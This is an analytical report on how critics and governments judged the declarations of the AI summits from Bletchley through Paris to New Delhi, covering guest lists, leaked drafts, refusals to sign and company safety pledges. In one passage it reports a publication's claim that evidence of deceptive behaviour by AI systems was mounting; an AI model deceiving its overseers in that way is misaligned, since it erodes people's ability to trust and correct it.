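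People disagree over open models, which developers release in full for anyone to use or modify. Clifford called this one of the hardest questions left unresolved after the summit. Supporters told him that open release makes powerful systems transparent and stops a few American companies from controlling them. Opponents said that nobody can take back a dangerous model once it is public. An assessor worried about concentrated power might therefore mark a declaration down for restricting open models, while one worried about weapons would mark it up for the same restriction.

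Mian thought the press had "massively oversold" the opposition between present-day and existential risks, and cited the mix of civil-society groups at Bletchley as evidence. The communique partly supports his view. But the government had chosen those groups, and it invited none of the open letter's three coordinators.

### Seoul: broader aims, smaller room

In November 2023, Clifford told the committee that South Korea and France had accepted their summits as AI safety summits, but that the hosts would decide the focus. Seoul then widened the agenda to safety, innovation and inclusivity.

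Someone who had signed the open letter might have seen inclusivity as an answer to the criticism of Bletchley, while the equal weight given to innovation might have worried people concerned about catastrophic risk, who could see it as the start of a weaker focus on safety. FLI is firmly among those concerned about catastrophic risk, but it reported the three aims without objection the day before the summit and asked governments to prioritise safety research "as a key element in furthering responsible AI innovation".

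Neither reading fits the Seoul texts very well. They were more detailed than the Bletchley Declaration on severe risks but weaker on trustworthy AI, so people who wanted more on everyday harms gained little from the new theme. The dilution reading looks more plausible after Paris, but a different host drafted that text.

Attendance also became less inclusive from 2023 to 2024. The counts below come from two UK government lists, *AI Safety Summit: confirmed attendees* (2023) and *AI Seoul Summit: participants list* (2024).

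| Organisations listed | Bletchley | Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| Academic and civil-society bodies | 46 | 9 |
| Companies and related organisations | 40 | 18 |
| Trade unions | 0 | 0 |

Kak said at Bletchley that she hoped a broader and more diverse group would attend the summit in Korea. The Seoul list includes the Ada Lovelace Institute and FLI, but not the AI Now Institute.

The British government said it limited Bletchley to about 100 participants to keep the discussion focused. In posts quoted by Tech Monitor, Clifford said it made sense to invite the firms building the most powerful models because the summit was "narrowly focused on frontier risk". The government also pointed to 24 pre-summit events run with bodies such as the Royal Society and the British Academy. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit: summary of pre-Summit engagement* (2023), participants broadly agreed with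 the focus on frontier risks but also raised deepfakes, discrimination and jobs. For Seoul, the UK government promised "select" leaders from industry, academia and civil society in its *AI Seoul Summit programme* (2024).

### Did access or money shape the verdicts?

Amnesty International complained that the Bletchley guest list "overwhelmingly" came from a narrow part of the AI industry. That is wrong by number of organisations, but the 46 academic and civil-society bodies include many universities and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government research funder that Clifford chaired. The imbalance was clearer on the second day, when the government invited nine AI developers, by Clifford's count. The AI Now Institute's *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* describes Kak as one of three civil-society representatives present.

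Being invited to a summit did not reliably lead to a favourable verdict. The AI Now Institute and Mozilla both signed the open letter and attended Bletchley, where Kak was among the sharpest critics. Ó hÉigeartaigh, of Cambridge, was one of the warmest commentators, although the attendee list includes no Cambridge institution. FLI attended both summits and thanked the organisers of the second, but still asked for binding rules. These few cases can't rule out a subtler effect on tone.

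Some assessors had also helped the host or offered to. The Royal Society and the British Academy ran official events before Bletchley. They then joined two other academies in the Academy of Medical Sciences' *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which calls for action on both immediate and longer-term concerns. FLI had written its own declaration, and a group that has written one may well judge the official text by how closely it matches theirs.

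Funding is harder to assess. The Bletchley list includes two philanthropic funders, the Omidyar Group and Open Philanthropy, which is a large funder of research on catastrophic AI risk. Their presence doesn't show which assessors they funded or whether the money affected anyone's judgment. Investigating that would require at least each group's accounts for 2023 and 2024.

Access may have given groups more advance knowledge of the texts than influence over them. The day before the Seoul summit, FLI already knew the title of the annex to the leaders' declaration. Its recommendations included joint work on risk thresholds and on proposals to be ready before the French summit, which was close to what the ministers adopted two days later. FLI had probably seen the drafts or heard what was in them, so the similarity is weak evidence that governments followed its advice.

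## What did critics find missing from the 2025 Paris statement, and how did governments reply?

The open letter of October 2023 appeared before governments had published the Bletchley declaration, but critics of the Paris statement could read a draft in advance. In the week before the summit, several people gave a version dated 30 January 2025 to Transformer, a publication on AI policy, which printed it in full in *Leaked*. The French government did not respond to a request for comment. On 11 February about 60 countries and organisations endorsed the final statement, which was so similar to the draft that criticisms of one also apply to the other. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign.

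### Reactions to the leaked draft

Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK's AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the draft statement "says effectively nothing except for platitudes". He found nothing concrete in it on technical research or government testing of AI systems. Andrea Miotti, executive director of the campaign group ControlAI, called the draft "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". He objected that governments were silent about superintelligent AI while the heads of AI companies openly admitted that it could end all life on Earth. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude" in Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*.

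An anonymous expert on AI governance wanted governments to declare that they would prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Companies might be able to build it within a few years. Earlier summits had not offered such a declaration, so the Paris statement could omit it without dropping any commitment. Bradley's complaint about testing, by contrast, concerns work that ministers had already planned at Seoul.

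Transformer explicitly compared the draft with Seoul and pointed out that the draft had neither risk thresholds nor a plan for reaching them. Transformer also said the draft did little about present-day harms, because it offered mainly "observatories" to study energy and jobs.

Nick Moës, director of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, was more positive. He called the energy observatory an "important step forward" and the planned platform for public interest AI "promising". But he wanted stronger international efforts against systemic risks and harms to particular groups.

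### How the safety critics judged the final text

The Ada Lovelace Institute criticised the statement on 10 February, before its official release. UKTN's *Paris AI summit declaration 'not strong enough' says Lovelace Institute* reports that the institute found neither the "safety commitments of previous summits" nor any tools for holding technology companies accountable. After the summit, its director, Gaia Marcus, repeated both points in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* and described a growing gap between the safety the public expects and what governments do to regulate.

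Marcus was right about the earlier commitments, at least those on thresholds and testing. Her point about accountability is also true, but earlier declarations had no accountability tools either, and the Paris signatories only weakened language that was already weak.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) went further than most critics. It called on countries not to sign the declaration, which it considered vague and unambitious, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. In recommendations dated 6 February, however, it thanked President Emmanuel Macron and his summit envoy, Anne Bouverot, for their "clear focus on Action" (Future of Life Institute, 2025). In *Devoid of any meaning* (Davies, 2025), FLI's president, Max Tegmark, called "appeasing words that lack substance" a step backwards for international collaboration and complained that the text did not address security threats.

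In her assessment for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Laura Caroli wrote that the concept of safety seemed to have "disappeared from the official summit documents". The statement still uses the word, so her point holds only for safety as something governments committed to work on. She partly excused the hosts because agreement was much harder to reach in Paris. Bletchley had about 100 participants, while France invited more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries.

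The larger number of signatories can't explain every omission, though, because most of the governments behind the Seoul plan for thresholds also endorsed the Paris statement. China and the newcomers might have objected to thresholds, but no public record shows that anyone asked them.

In *The Paris Summit*, an assessment for the European Policy Centre in Brussels, Torchio (2025) found "no substantial commitments to AI safety" in the declaration. The first full International AI Safety Report had come out a week before the summit, giving governments an obvious occasion to respond to its findings, but they did not mention it in the statement.

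Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who had called the Bletchley declaration an important step forward, was much gloomier about Paris. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary published by the British defence think tank RUSI but giving only his own views, he called the leaked text "vague" and "fluffy". He wrote that the organisers had cut discussion of risk out of the programme. Companies' safety frameworks and new security threats were discussed only at events that participants had hurriedly arranged in hotels around the city, and the safety report was discussed in a back room. He thought current harms also got notably little attention at the summit.

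### What other critics welcomed

Some people who judge a declaration by how well it protects those affected by systems already in use viewed the Paris statement more favourably. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI welcomed the shift away from "'AI safety' rhetoric" about existential threats and towards human rights, sustainability and work. They saw what Russell considered negligent as part of an improvement.

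Most rights groups approved of the subjects the Paris statement covered but found no duties in it. In *AI Action Summit*, the digital rights organisation Access Now credits the statement with "the right intentions" but faults its lack of tangible action, which it attributes to geopolitics. Access Now compared the statement with a series of UN General Assembly resolutions. By its account, these assert that human rights law must apply throughout the life of an AI system and rule out systems that cannot comply with it. The Paris signatories acknowledged the resolutions, but on human rights law they only called for "a global reflection". The resolutions are not binding either, so the signatories could have repeated the stronger wording without taking on a legal duty.

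Jessica Galissaire of Renaissance Numérique, a French think tank, made a similar point to Davies. She said the signatories "just committed to talking more" about fundamental rights. She also doubted that so many governments agreed on what "sustainable" and "inclusive" meant. David Leslie of The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, thought the statement did not deal adequately with real-world harms and the summit did not deal adequately with unequal access to computing power.

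In *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders welcomed the statement's reference to information integrity, which was missing from the Seoul Declaration. But signatories had promised only to "keep addressing the risks" and set out no practical steps for regulating the industry. The organisation asked for legal liability for developers, payment to news publishers and criminal penalties for some deepfakes.

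eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, praised the statement's "explicit and strong call" to avoid market concentration. The call is explicit, but it appears only in a list of priorities, and none of the actions that follow deals with competition between AI companies.

Critics also disagreed about the environmental parts. Müller and Spielkamp wrote in *AI Action Summit in Paris*, for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, that the debate about AI's own sustainability had entered international politics and was "there to stay". Galissaire looked forward to the energy observatory. Access Now thought the Coalition for Sustainable AI was weak from the start because its members had made no binding promise and put up no money. *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West* objected that people too often took sustainability to mean using AI to help the environment, when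 AI itself was straining the climate. This is a fairer criticism of the summit than of the statement, in which governments welcomed a study of AI's energy use.

Several critics preferred Current AI, a new foundation for public interest AI launched alongside the declaration, to the declaration itself. Access Now welcomed it, and Marcus did too, provided that it got enough support and stayed independent. Mike Bracken of the consultancy Public Digital told Computer Weekly that summits matter when they produce "institutions, money, change and delivery", and that the foundation was far more important than the communique. His argument is a good defence of the summit, but it doesn't answer the safety critics, because Current AI was not set up to test frontier models or define risk thresholds.

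### What the summit's own consultation had asked for

Civil society also had a chance to influence the statement before governments wrote it. Between September and December 2024, five organisations, including The Future Society and the civic-participation platform Make.org, ran two open consultations in partnership with the summit. They presented the results in Paris on 9 December, five weeks before the European Commission first showed a draft to officials from the member states.

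*What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024) reports the results of a Make.org online consultation that asked the question in its title. The consultation drew 11,661 participants, 575 proposals and 121,325 votes between 16 September and 4 November. Participants could vote for a proposal, against it or neutrally. The analysts grouped similar proposals into ideas and called an idea popular if its proposals had more than 60% of votes in favour. They found 15 popular ideas and nine controversial ones.

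Of the popular ideas, the one with the most proposals behind it (34) was to monitor the spread of AI and keep it under human control, partly to prevent a possible "loss of control". Participants also supported stronger laws, a common global framework and independent access to models for researchers. They were divided over a complete ban on AI. Some people who answered the summit's own question were therefore concerned about loss of control, although the analysts grouped it with milder worries, such as keeping human contact in teaching. The 15 ideas do not include risk thresholds for frontier models.

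The Future Society consulted more than 200 people from universities, non-profit organisations, trade unions and scientific bodies on five continents. Its *Citizens and Experts Unite* reports "strong support" for accountability measures, including a report card on whether AI companies keep their commitments and "clear thresholds for oversight". The call for thresholds came mainly from the experts. The organisers' joint announcement, *Consultations ahead of the AI Summit*, adds further proposals under the same five priorities. The table compares these proposals with the statement.

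| Priority | What the consultations proposed | What the Paris signatories wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Global governance | A scientific panel on AI risks; new ways for civil society and the Global South to take part | Reaffirmed a commitment to a UN panel on AI in general; recognised the need for inclusive dialogue |
| Safe and responsible AI | A report card on companies' commitments; clear thresholds for oversight | Noted the voluntary commitments from earlier summits; nothing on thresholds |
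| Education and work | A global education initiative; a task force on disruption to jobs | Recognised the need to learn more through a network of observatories |
| Environment | A public ranking of models by sustainability; mandatory efficiency standards | Welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use; no standards |
| Public interest | A shared "AI Commons"; a global charter | Founding members launched a platform and incubator |

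The signatories took up all five subjects in some form, following the proposals on public interest AI most closely and those on company accountability least. Proposals to study something fared much better than proposals to limit it, and the statement includes none of the measures that would have put pressure on companies (the report card, the thresholds and the mandatory standards).

The consultation is limited evidence of public opinion, because its 11,661 participants chose to take part and are not a representative sample, and because a question about the public good invites ideas for using AI as well as controlling it. Neither summary of the expert consultation gives the number of the 200 who wanted thresholds, or the level of risk that would trigger one. The consultation is still a useful test of the hosts' openness, because the French government had supported it and received the results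 in time. Bouverot thanked the participants and said she was glad they were "calling us to action because it is the aim of the Summit", but did not say which of their proposals the government would accept.

### Why France widened the agenda

France organised the summit around public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Macron wanted to present AI as an opportunity and include more of the world in the discussion. He also wanted investment, and announced €109 billion for AI in France. Torchio criticised the declaration but called Macron's ambition to cover subjects such as climate and energy "commendable". In Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review*, people who had followed the summit agreed that it made more room for competing ideas about AI's purpose, but they worried about the push for deregulation.

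This is a reasonable reply to anyone who thought Bletchley was too narrow, and it explains why the Paris statement added jobs, culture and energy. But it doesn't explain why the statement had to drop thresholds, since a single sentence would have been enough to keep them.

Bouverot's view of catastrophic risks would explain the omission. According to Transformer, she dismissed them as "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them. Transformer replied that evidence of deceptive behaviour in AI systems was mounting. Bouverot also contradicted her own government, which had endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts. If new evidence had changed the government's position, nobody in France published it.

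The United States may also have influenced what the statement left out. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that, on the first day of the summit, the Times reported that American officials had stipulated that the statement must not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The final text does not mention existential risk, but it does refer to the UN and to AI's energy use. Either the hosts resisted two of the three demands, or they had never planned to mention existential risk. The leaked draft already omitted existential risk only ten days after President Trump took office, and Bouverot's remarks suggest that France needed little persuading.

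Macron defended international rules, but he was responding to the Americans, not the safety critics. Speaking after the US vice-president, JD Vance, he called the rules "the foundation, alongside innovation and acceleration" of AI's future, according to TRT World's *US puts Europe, China on notice over excessive AI regulation*. Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister and co-chair, called for shared governance that would address risks and build trust. Both leaders asked for more governance than they had put in the statement.

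### Vance's case against leading with safety

Vance told the summit that he was not there to talk about AI safety. ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI* quotes him as saying that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but "will be won by building".

Tasioulas and his colleagues found several arguments behind the slogan in Vance's speech. Vance suspected that large companies ask for safety rules to keep smaller rivals out of the market. He wanted AI to be free of "ideological bias" and feared that governments would use it for censorship. He thought AI could raise wages and create jobs if regulators did not stifle it, and that it needed a lot of energy.

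Some large companies did ask for more attention to safety, so the argument about them needs an answer. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". But a company's stake in a rule doesn't show whether the danger the rule addresses is real, and many of the people demanding rules, such as Russell, did not run AI companies. Tasioulas and his colleagues added that anyone serious about fair competition would also have to enforce competition law against the biggest firms. Jeni Tennison of Connected by Data, one of the groups behind the 2023 open letter, told Computer Weekly that Vance was championing competition and worker voice, "the very things regulation is needed for".

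In his speech, Vance attacked binding European laws, including the EU's rules for online platforms and data protection, but the Paris statement was voluntary. It also included some of his themes, such as good jobs and avoiding market concentration. His speech explains why the United States would have opposed new safety commitments, but it doesn't fully explain why the country refused to sign a text that had hardly any.

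American officials gave no clear reason for refusing to sign. CSIS reported that they disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Bradley had predicted these objections from the leaked draft. If these accounts are right, the United States thought the statement said too much about topics other than frontier safety.

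### Does Britain's refusal support the critics?

Britain said the opposite. A government spokesperson told CNBC that the declaration "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". NBC Los Angeles' *U.S. and Britain snub international AI accord in Paris* reports this statement and the government's assurance that it had agreed to sign other commitments in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. Tegmark took the refusals as support for his view and said the text's weakness "led countries not to sign". That is probably wrong about the United States, but it matches Britain's official explanation.

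There are reasons to believe that explanation. Britain had started the summit series because of frontier risk. Ó hÉigeartaigh quotes its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, who represented the government in Paris, as saying that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". Britain also signed other documents at the same summit, so it was not boycotting the whole French agenda.

The spokesperson did not say what wording Britain would have accepted. "National security" could mean the misuse of frontier models for biological or cyber attacks, which would put Britain close to Tegmark and Miotti. It could also mean defence, which was outside the statement's scope, or competition with China. The phrase doesn't necessarily refer to loss of control, and it has nothing to do with Marcus's complaint about corporate accountability.

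Other observers suspected that Britain was following the United States. Tasioulas and his colleagues saw "strategic alignment", along with an older British preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. In New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025), Faisal Lalani of the Global Center on AI Governance suggested that Britain probably feared the Americans would stop working with its AI institute. Tennison could not tell whether the government objected to any particular part of the text or was "simply trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors".

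None of them had direct evidence of the government's reasoning, but Bradley had told Transformer beforehand that if it was not in the American interest to sign, Britain should "strongly consider also declining". Politico had reported the day before Vance's speech that Britain would not sign, so the decision was not simply a reaction to the speech.

Britain's later conduct counts against its explanation for refusing the Paris statement. In February 2026, Britain and the United States both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which has even less on frontier safety. If Britain had refused the Paris statement mainly because it was weak on security, it would have had as much reason to refuse the New Delhi one. Both decisions are what one would expect from a government that wanted to stay in step with Washington. The new host and a year of diplomacy may also have mattered, so this doesn't settle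 the question. Britain's refusal is some evidence that the Paris text was thin, which anyone can see by reading it, but very weak evidence that Britain shared the critics' worry about catastrophic risk.

Critics disagreed about whether refusing to sign was the right response to a weak text. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, wanted bolder action against AI-generated misinformation but still thought Britain should have signed. In its press release *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), the charity worried that staying out would damage the country's reputation on safe and trustworthy AI. FLI had urged against signing. Signing would have given Britain a say in whatever followed, but it would also have meant endorsing a text without the commitments Britain had negotiated at Seoul.

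### Whether to try again

By the end of the Paris summit, India was known to be the next host, and the critics disagreed about what to ask of the next summit. Tegmark wanted it to "reset the conversation" and lead to decisive action on controllable AI. Torchio thought the series, despite its limits, was still the best hope for coordinating on regulation and safety.

Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it would be a mistake to steer the Indian summit back towards Bletchley's goals. He argued that a meeting about growth, inclusion and extreme risk would confuse separate problems and set the people working on them against each other. He wanted a smaller process for frontier safety and security, run with technical and security experts, which the United States might accept because it would not bring broad regulation. Institutes in Britain and the United States could test models together and bring in other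 countries later, and a state such as Singapore could help connect them with China.

His plan, however, would give up the joint declarations that a large group of governments had signed at the summits, acknowledging the risks of frontier AI. A small group of institutes can't do that for them. Some European officials were ready to go further than he was, and told CSIS they were considering asking for no further summits.

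## How was the 2026 New Delhi declaration judged, and how did its backers defend it?

India published the New Delhi declaration on 21 February 2026, a day late, to give more governments time to sign. It was not the reset on safety that Max Tegmark had asked for after the Paris summit. Critics thought it required almost nothing of its signatories, while its defenders thought most countries had more urgent concerns about AI than the risks of the next frontier model.

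### What critics found missing

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that works on advanced AI, found no reference in the declaration to frontier AI or its risks. Its *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* describes the text as "largely aspirational language drawn from past UN resolutions". IAPS contrasted the text with forecasts that company heads made at the same summit. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that early forms of superintelligence could be "a couple of years away", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI might arrive within five years. Governments had reason to be sceptical, since both men have products to sell, but they could have kept a sentence on severe risk without believing either forecast.

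In *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, Mark Brakel, director of policy at the Future of Life Institute, told Nolan (2026) that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that none of it had reached the official outcome.

Ashley Casovan, who runs the AI governance centre of a privacy professionals' association, was much more positive than Brakel. She heard more about global cooperation and shared tools than she had expected, and wrote that it "almost seemed like a shift back" to the discussions at Bletchley (Casovan (2026), in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*). Their accounts are compatible because Casovan mostly described the tone of the meetings and Brakel the results.

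Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises" in an AFP report carried by Free Malaysia Today. She also thought American support for it, after the United States refused to sign the Paris declaration, showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved" and did not meaningfully protect the public.

The first criticism is fair, but the second is harder to support because a government's signature is only indirect evidence of what companies want. Abel Torres, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, said the American delegation's focus on deployment benefited American firms, but he was praising the delegation's position rather than the declaration. China and the EU endorsed the same text. Altman called at the summit for an international AI body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would go far beyond anything in the declaration.

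Stuart Russell had accused governments of "negligence" over the Paris text, but he was gentler this time. He told AFP that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that countries should build on them to make binding law. AFP presented this as a comment on the declaration, whereas Nolan quoted a very similar remark about the company pledges. Russell probably meant the pledges, since the declaration contains so few commitments. He may also have been gentler because he expected less by then.

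Rights organisations objected to the lack of binding safeguards. According to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism*, Amnesty International said the summit had secured no concrete commitments to halt "destructive practices" by governments and technology companies, such as predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated welfare. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, wrote that the summit promised "little more than spectacle". A coalition of similar groups complained that the organisers had not meaningfully taken up grassroots organisations' proposals for transparency duties and independent oversight.

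Amnesty warned in 2024 that automated welfare systems in India and elsewhere could wrongly deny people benefits because of faulty data or biased algorithms. A government could endorse everything the New Delhi declaration says about inclusion and still run such a system without checking it.

### The two company pledges

On 19 February, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, two voluntary pledges by AI companies. Thirteen developers signed, according to Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India. *The Big Picture* (2026), an account of the summit by the consultancy The Asia Group, names eleven of them: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket.

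Under the first pledge, companies study how people use their AI systems and publish anonymised, aggregated findings by the next summit. They can do so directly or through international collaborations (Kumar, 2026, *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework*). India's IT ministry said the data would help governments limit "risks associated with technological change", Global Government Forum reported. The ministry's examples were about jobs, skills and productivity, and did not include weapons or loss of control.

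Under the second pledge, companies strengthen how they evaluate their systems in under-represented languages and cultural settings, and help develop the tools and benchmarks needed to do so. The Asia Group expected the companies to report progress on both pledges through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 scheme in which developers disclose how they manage risk.

The table compares these pledges with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made at Seoul. The Seoul column is based on the IAPS summary and the text in ETO's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), from a public archive of AI policy documents.

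| Subject | Seoul 2024 | New Delhi 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risks | Assess them across a model's lifecycle | Nothing |
| Risk thresholds | Define the level at which a risk becomes intolerable | Nothing |
| Stopping | Do not develop or deploy a model whose risks cannot be kept below the thresholds | Nothing |
| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) for severe and novel threats | Evaluation across languages and cultures |
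| Security | Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from hackers and insiders | Nothing |
| Outside scrutiny | Encourage third parties to find and report problems | Nothing specific |
| Publication | A safety framework on severe risks, due by the Paris summit | Usage findings, due by the Geneva summit |

Nolan's article calls the New Delhi pledges "a pair of safety commitments", but neither deals with frontier safety. IAPS called them a retreat from Seoul. The New Delhi summit did ask for less, but its pledges did not cancel the earlier ones. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, lists 20 signatories of the Seoul pledges. They include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, which also made the New Delhi pledges and remained answerable for both.

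The first pledge probably changed little for at least one company. Three days before Vaishnaw's announcement, Anthropic had released its *India Country Brief* (2026), which used about a million conversations from November 2025 to show how people in different countries used the company's chatbot. The pledge could matter more for companies that publish no such reports. In *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies and civil-society groups, welcomed the use of such data to understand AI's effects.

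The second pledge is more plausibly new. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, called it a "massive step forward" that followed years of work by researchers and civil-society groups. Many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one test, and developers often translate tests from English. A translated health test might include few questions about tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in the West, so a model could pass it and still give Indian users bad advice.

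But Bhatia and her colleagues feared the pledge could become a "box-checking exercise". They wanted evaluators independent of the companies and regular publication of the results. The pledge counts as a commitment on trustworthiness because it has a named actor and an action. But unless a company publishes its results, outsiders can't tell whether it has improved its model in Hindi or merely tested it.

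### Is a library of tools a trustworthiness commitment?

The main new item on trustworthiness in the declaration itself is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of testing tools, benchmarks and good practice. Members of the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI met in Chennai in December 2025, with an agenda that included the need for a repository (CeRAI, *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI*, 2025). Singh and colleagues report that the group proposed an "AI Safety Commons" for testing and evaluating systems in the Global South. The Trusted AI Commons appears to be the same project, with "Safety" replaced by "Trusted" in the name.

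Some of the tools were to come from an open call announced at the summit on 17 February. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, ran the call with India, the UK AI Security Institute, Mozilla and others. The organisers invited people everywhere to submit, by 31 March, open-source tools for checking the safety, security and trustworthiness of AI systems. They compared these tools to early open-source antivirus software, which helped people without technical training protect their computers. They argued that many existing tools for testing AI are proprietary or too difficult for non-specialists to use.

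A health ministry without its own testing institute could use an open tool to check whether a chatbot invents medical advice. That might protect patients better than the Bletchley governments' resolve to work together on trustworthy AI.

The Commons still isn't a trustworthiness commitment, because a ministry could test a chatbot, find that it fails and buy it anyway without breaking any promise in the declaration. Its tools would support such a commitment if governments agreed, for example, to use them on the systems they buy and publish the results.

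### India's case for access first

India argued that access to AI was the first concern of most countries. Few of them will build a frontier model, and many lack computing power, data in their own languages and people who can adapt a model to local needs. *Democratising AI*, from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, argues that countries need the resources and skills to build and change AI tools as well as access to them. On this view, a country that can only rent AI from abroad has little say over how it works, however safe the developer says it is.

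Singh and colleagues give the strongest version of the argument. They write that the developers of frontier models should not shape the rules alone, because those rules could entrench the existing concentration of power. They treat development as a legitimate organising principle for international cooperation, equal to safety rather than something to address afterwards. Some critics of Bletchley had made a similar complaint in 2023.

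*Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), by the Washington think tank Brookings, interprets the shift towards adoption in much the same way. It says much of the world wants to use AI and fears being excluded by cost, regulation or systems that don't suit local needs. Brookings also thought safety had survived as practical work on testing and standards. For instance, Yoshua Bengio presented the second International AI Safety Report in New Delhi, and panels discussed how hard it is to test models that outgrow existing benchmarks.

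This is a good reason to add access to the agenda, but not to remove severe risk. If a frontier model helps someone release a pathogen, countries without AI companies will suffer too, and they can't regulate the developer themselves. They arguably have more to gain than the United States or China from a promise by those two governments to test such models. The declaration could also have included a sentence on testing without making computing power more expensive in Kenya.

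The declaration is also weak by India's own standard. Nolan points out that the United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and that the declaration calls for fair access without addressing that concentration. India's main answer was the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a separate framework for sharing basic AI resources, but it is voluntary.

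### Kratsios and the American signature

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, led the American delegation. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he told the summit on 20 February. In the published text of his speech, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), he welcomed the move from "safety" to "action" to "impact" in the summits' names but suspected the change was mostly cosmetic. He thought international forums still kept up an "atmosphere of fear", and warned that countries could abandon the promise of AI as they had abandoned that of nuclear power for decades.

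Kratsios also argued that a policy focus on "safety and speculative risks" protects established companies from competition, as JD Vance had claimed in Paris, and that it shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. The second claim was better suited to an audience in New Delhi, but Kratsios gave little support for it. The additional barriers he listed for developing countries were money and technical skills, not safety rules.

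The United States endorsed the declaration the next day. Kratsios had advised other countries against joining international efforts that were "purely symbolic" or took away their self-determination. The declaration is non-binding, so it could hardly take away self-determination. Given its endorsement, the US government presumably thought the declaration had some practical or diplomatic value.

Brookings suggested that the endorsement might show some openness to voluntary cooperation, even from an administration that rejects binding rules. It cited Kratsios's remark that both regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks are necessary. In the speech, however, he was talking about earning the American public's trust through a national framework, so the remark is weak evidence of his views on cooperation abroad, and the signature itself is better evidence.

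The same passage may help explain why the United States could accept the text. Kratsios treated trust as something people need before they adopt AI, and the declaration similarly links trustworthy AI to social and economic benefits. A government can agree with that purely because it wants more people to use AI.

### What is it worth to have both powers sign?

The United States and China endorsed the same summit text for the first time since Bletchley, which was not guaranteed after the United States had refused to sign in Paris. Singh and colleagues saw this as a success for India in balancing very different approaches to AI. Part of the value of such a text is that it keeps both countries in a process that might later take up harder questions, and gives other governments a document they can cite to either country.

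Yet neither China nor the United States had to change its position to endorse the declaration, because the text left their dispute alone. Chen Jiachang, the vice-minister who led the Chinese delegation, called for deeper cooperation on global AI governance, IAPS reported, while Kratsios rejected global governance outright. Russia and Ukraine also endorsed the declaration, as did Iran and Israel, according to Millennium Post's *AI for All*. Getting all these countries to endorse it took diplomacy, but their agreement also suggests that the text contained little that any of them would refuse.

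The comparison with Bletchley is less flattering to India, because the two countries had agreed on more there, including the possibility of catastrophic harm.

### Does a longer list need a weaker text?

The comparison between Paris and New Delhi suggests that weaker declarations attract more signatories. Fifty-eight countries signed the Paris statement, without the United States or the United Kingdom, and it at least acknowledged the earlier summits' commitments. The New Delhi declaration had 90 signatories, including both countries, but did not acknowledge those commitments. The Asia Group thought that the preference for non-binding frameworks had made it easier to join.

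This is to be expected because each additional government may object to a different sentence, and a host that wants the support of them all has to avoid wording that any of them objects to. Reusing language from UN resolutions makes this easier, since most governments have already accepted it.

But the bargaining may not have happened in that order. India had almost settled the wording by 10 February, so it did not weaken the text when it delayed publication to collect more signatures. The list also grew after publication, when the text was fixed. The result would look the same whether India softened earlier drafts to attract more countries or wanted a text about development from the start.

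The American decisions don't fit a simple trade-off either. The United States reportedly objected to the language on inclusivity and the environment in Paris, yet in New Delhi it endorsed a text that says AI's benefits should be "shared by humanity" and stresses energy-efficient systems because of AI's growing demands on natural resources. Something other than wording probably mattered too. On 20 February, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor and mineral supply chains. The two countries also promised, in a bilateral declaration, an approach to AI that is "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". The American endorsement of the summit text may have been part of the same improvement in relations.

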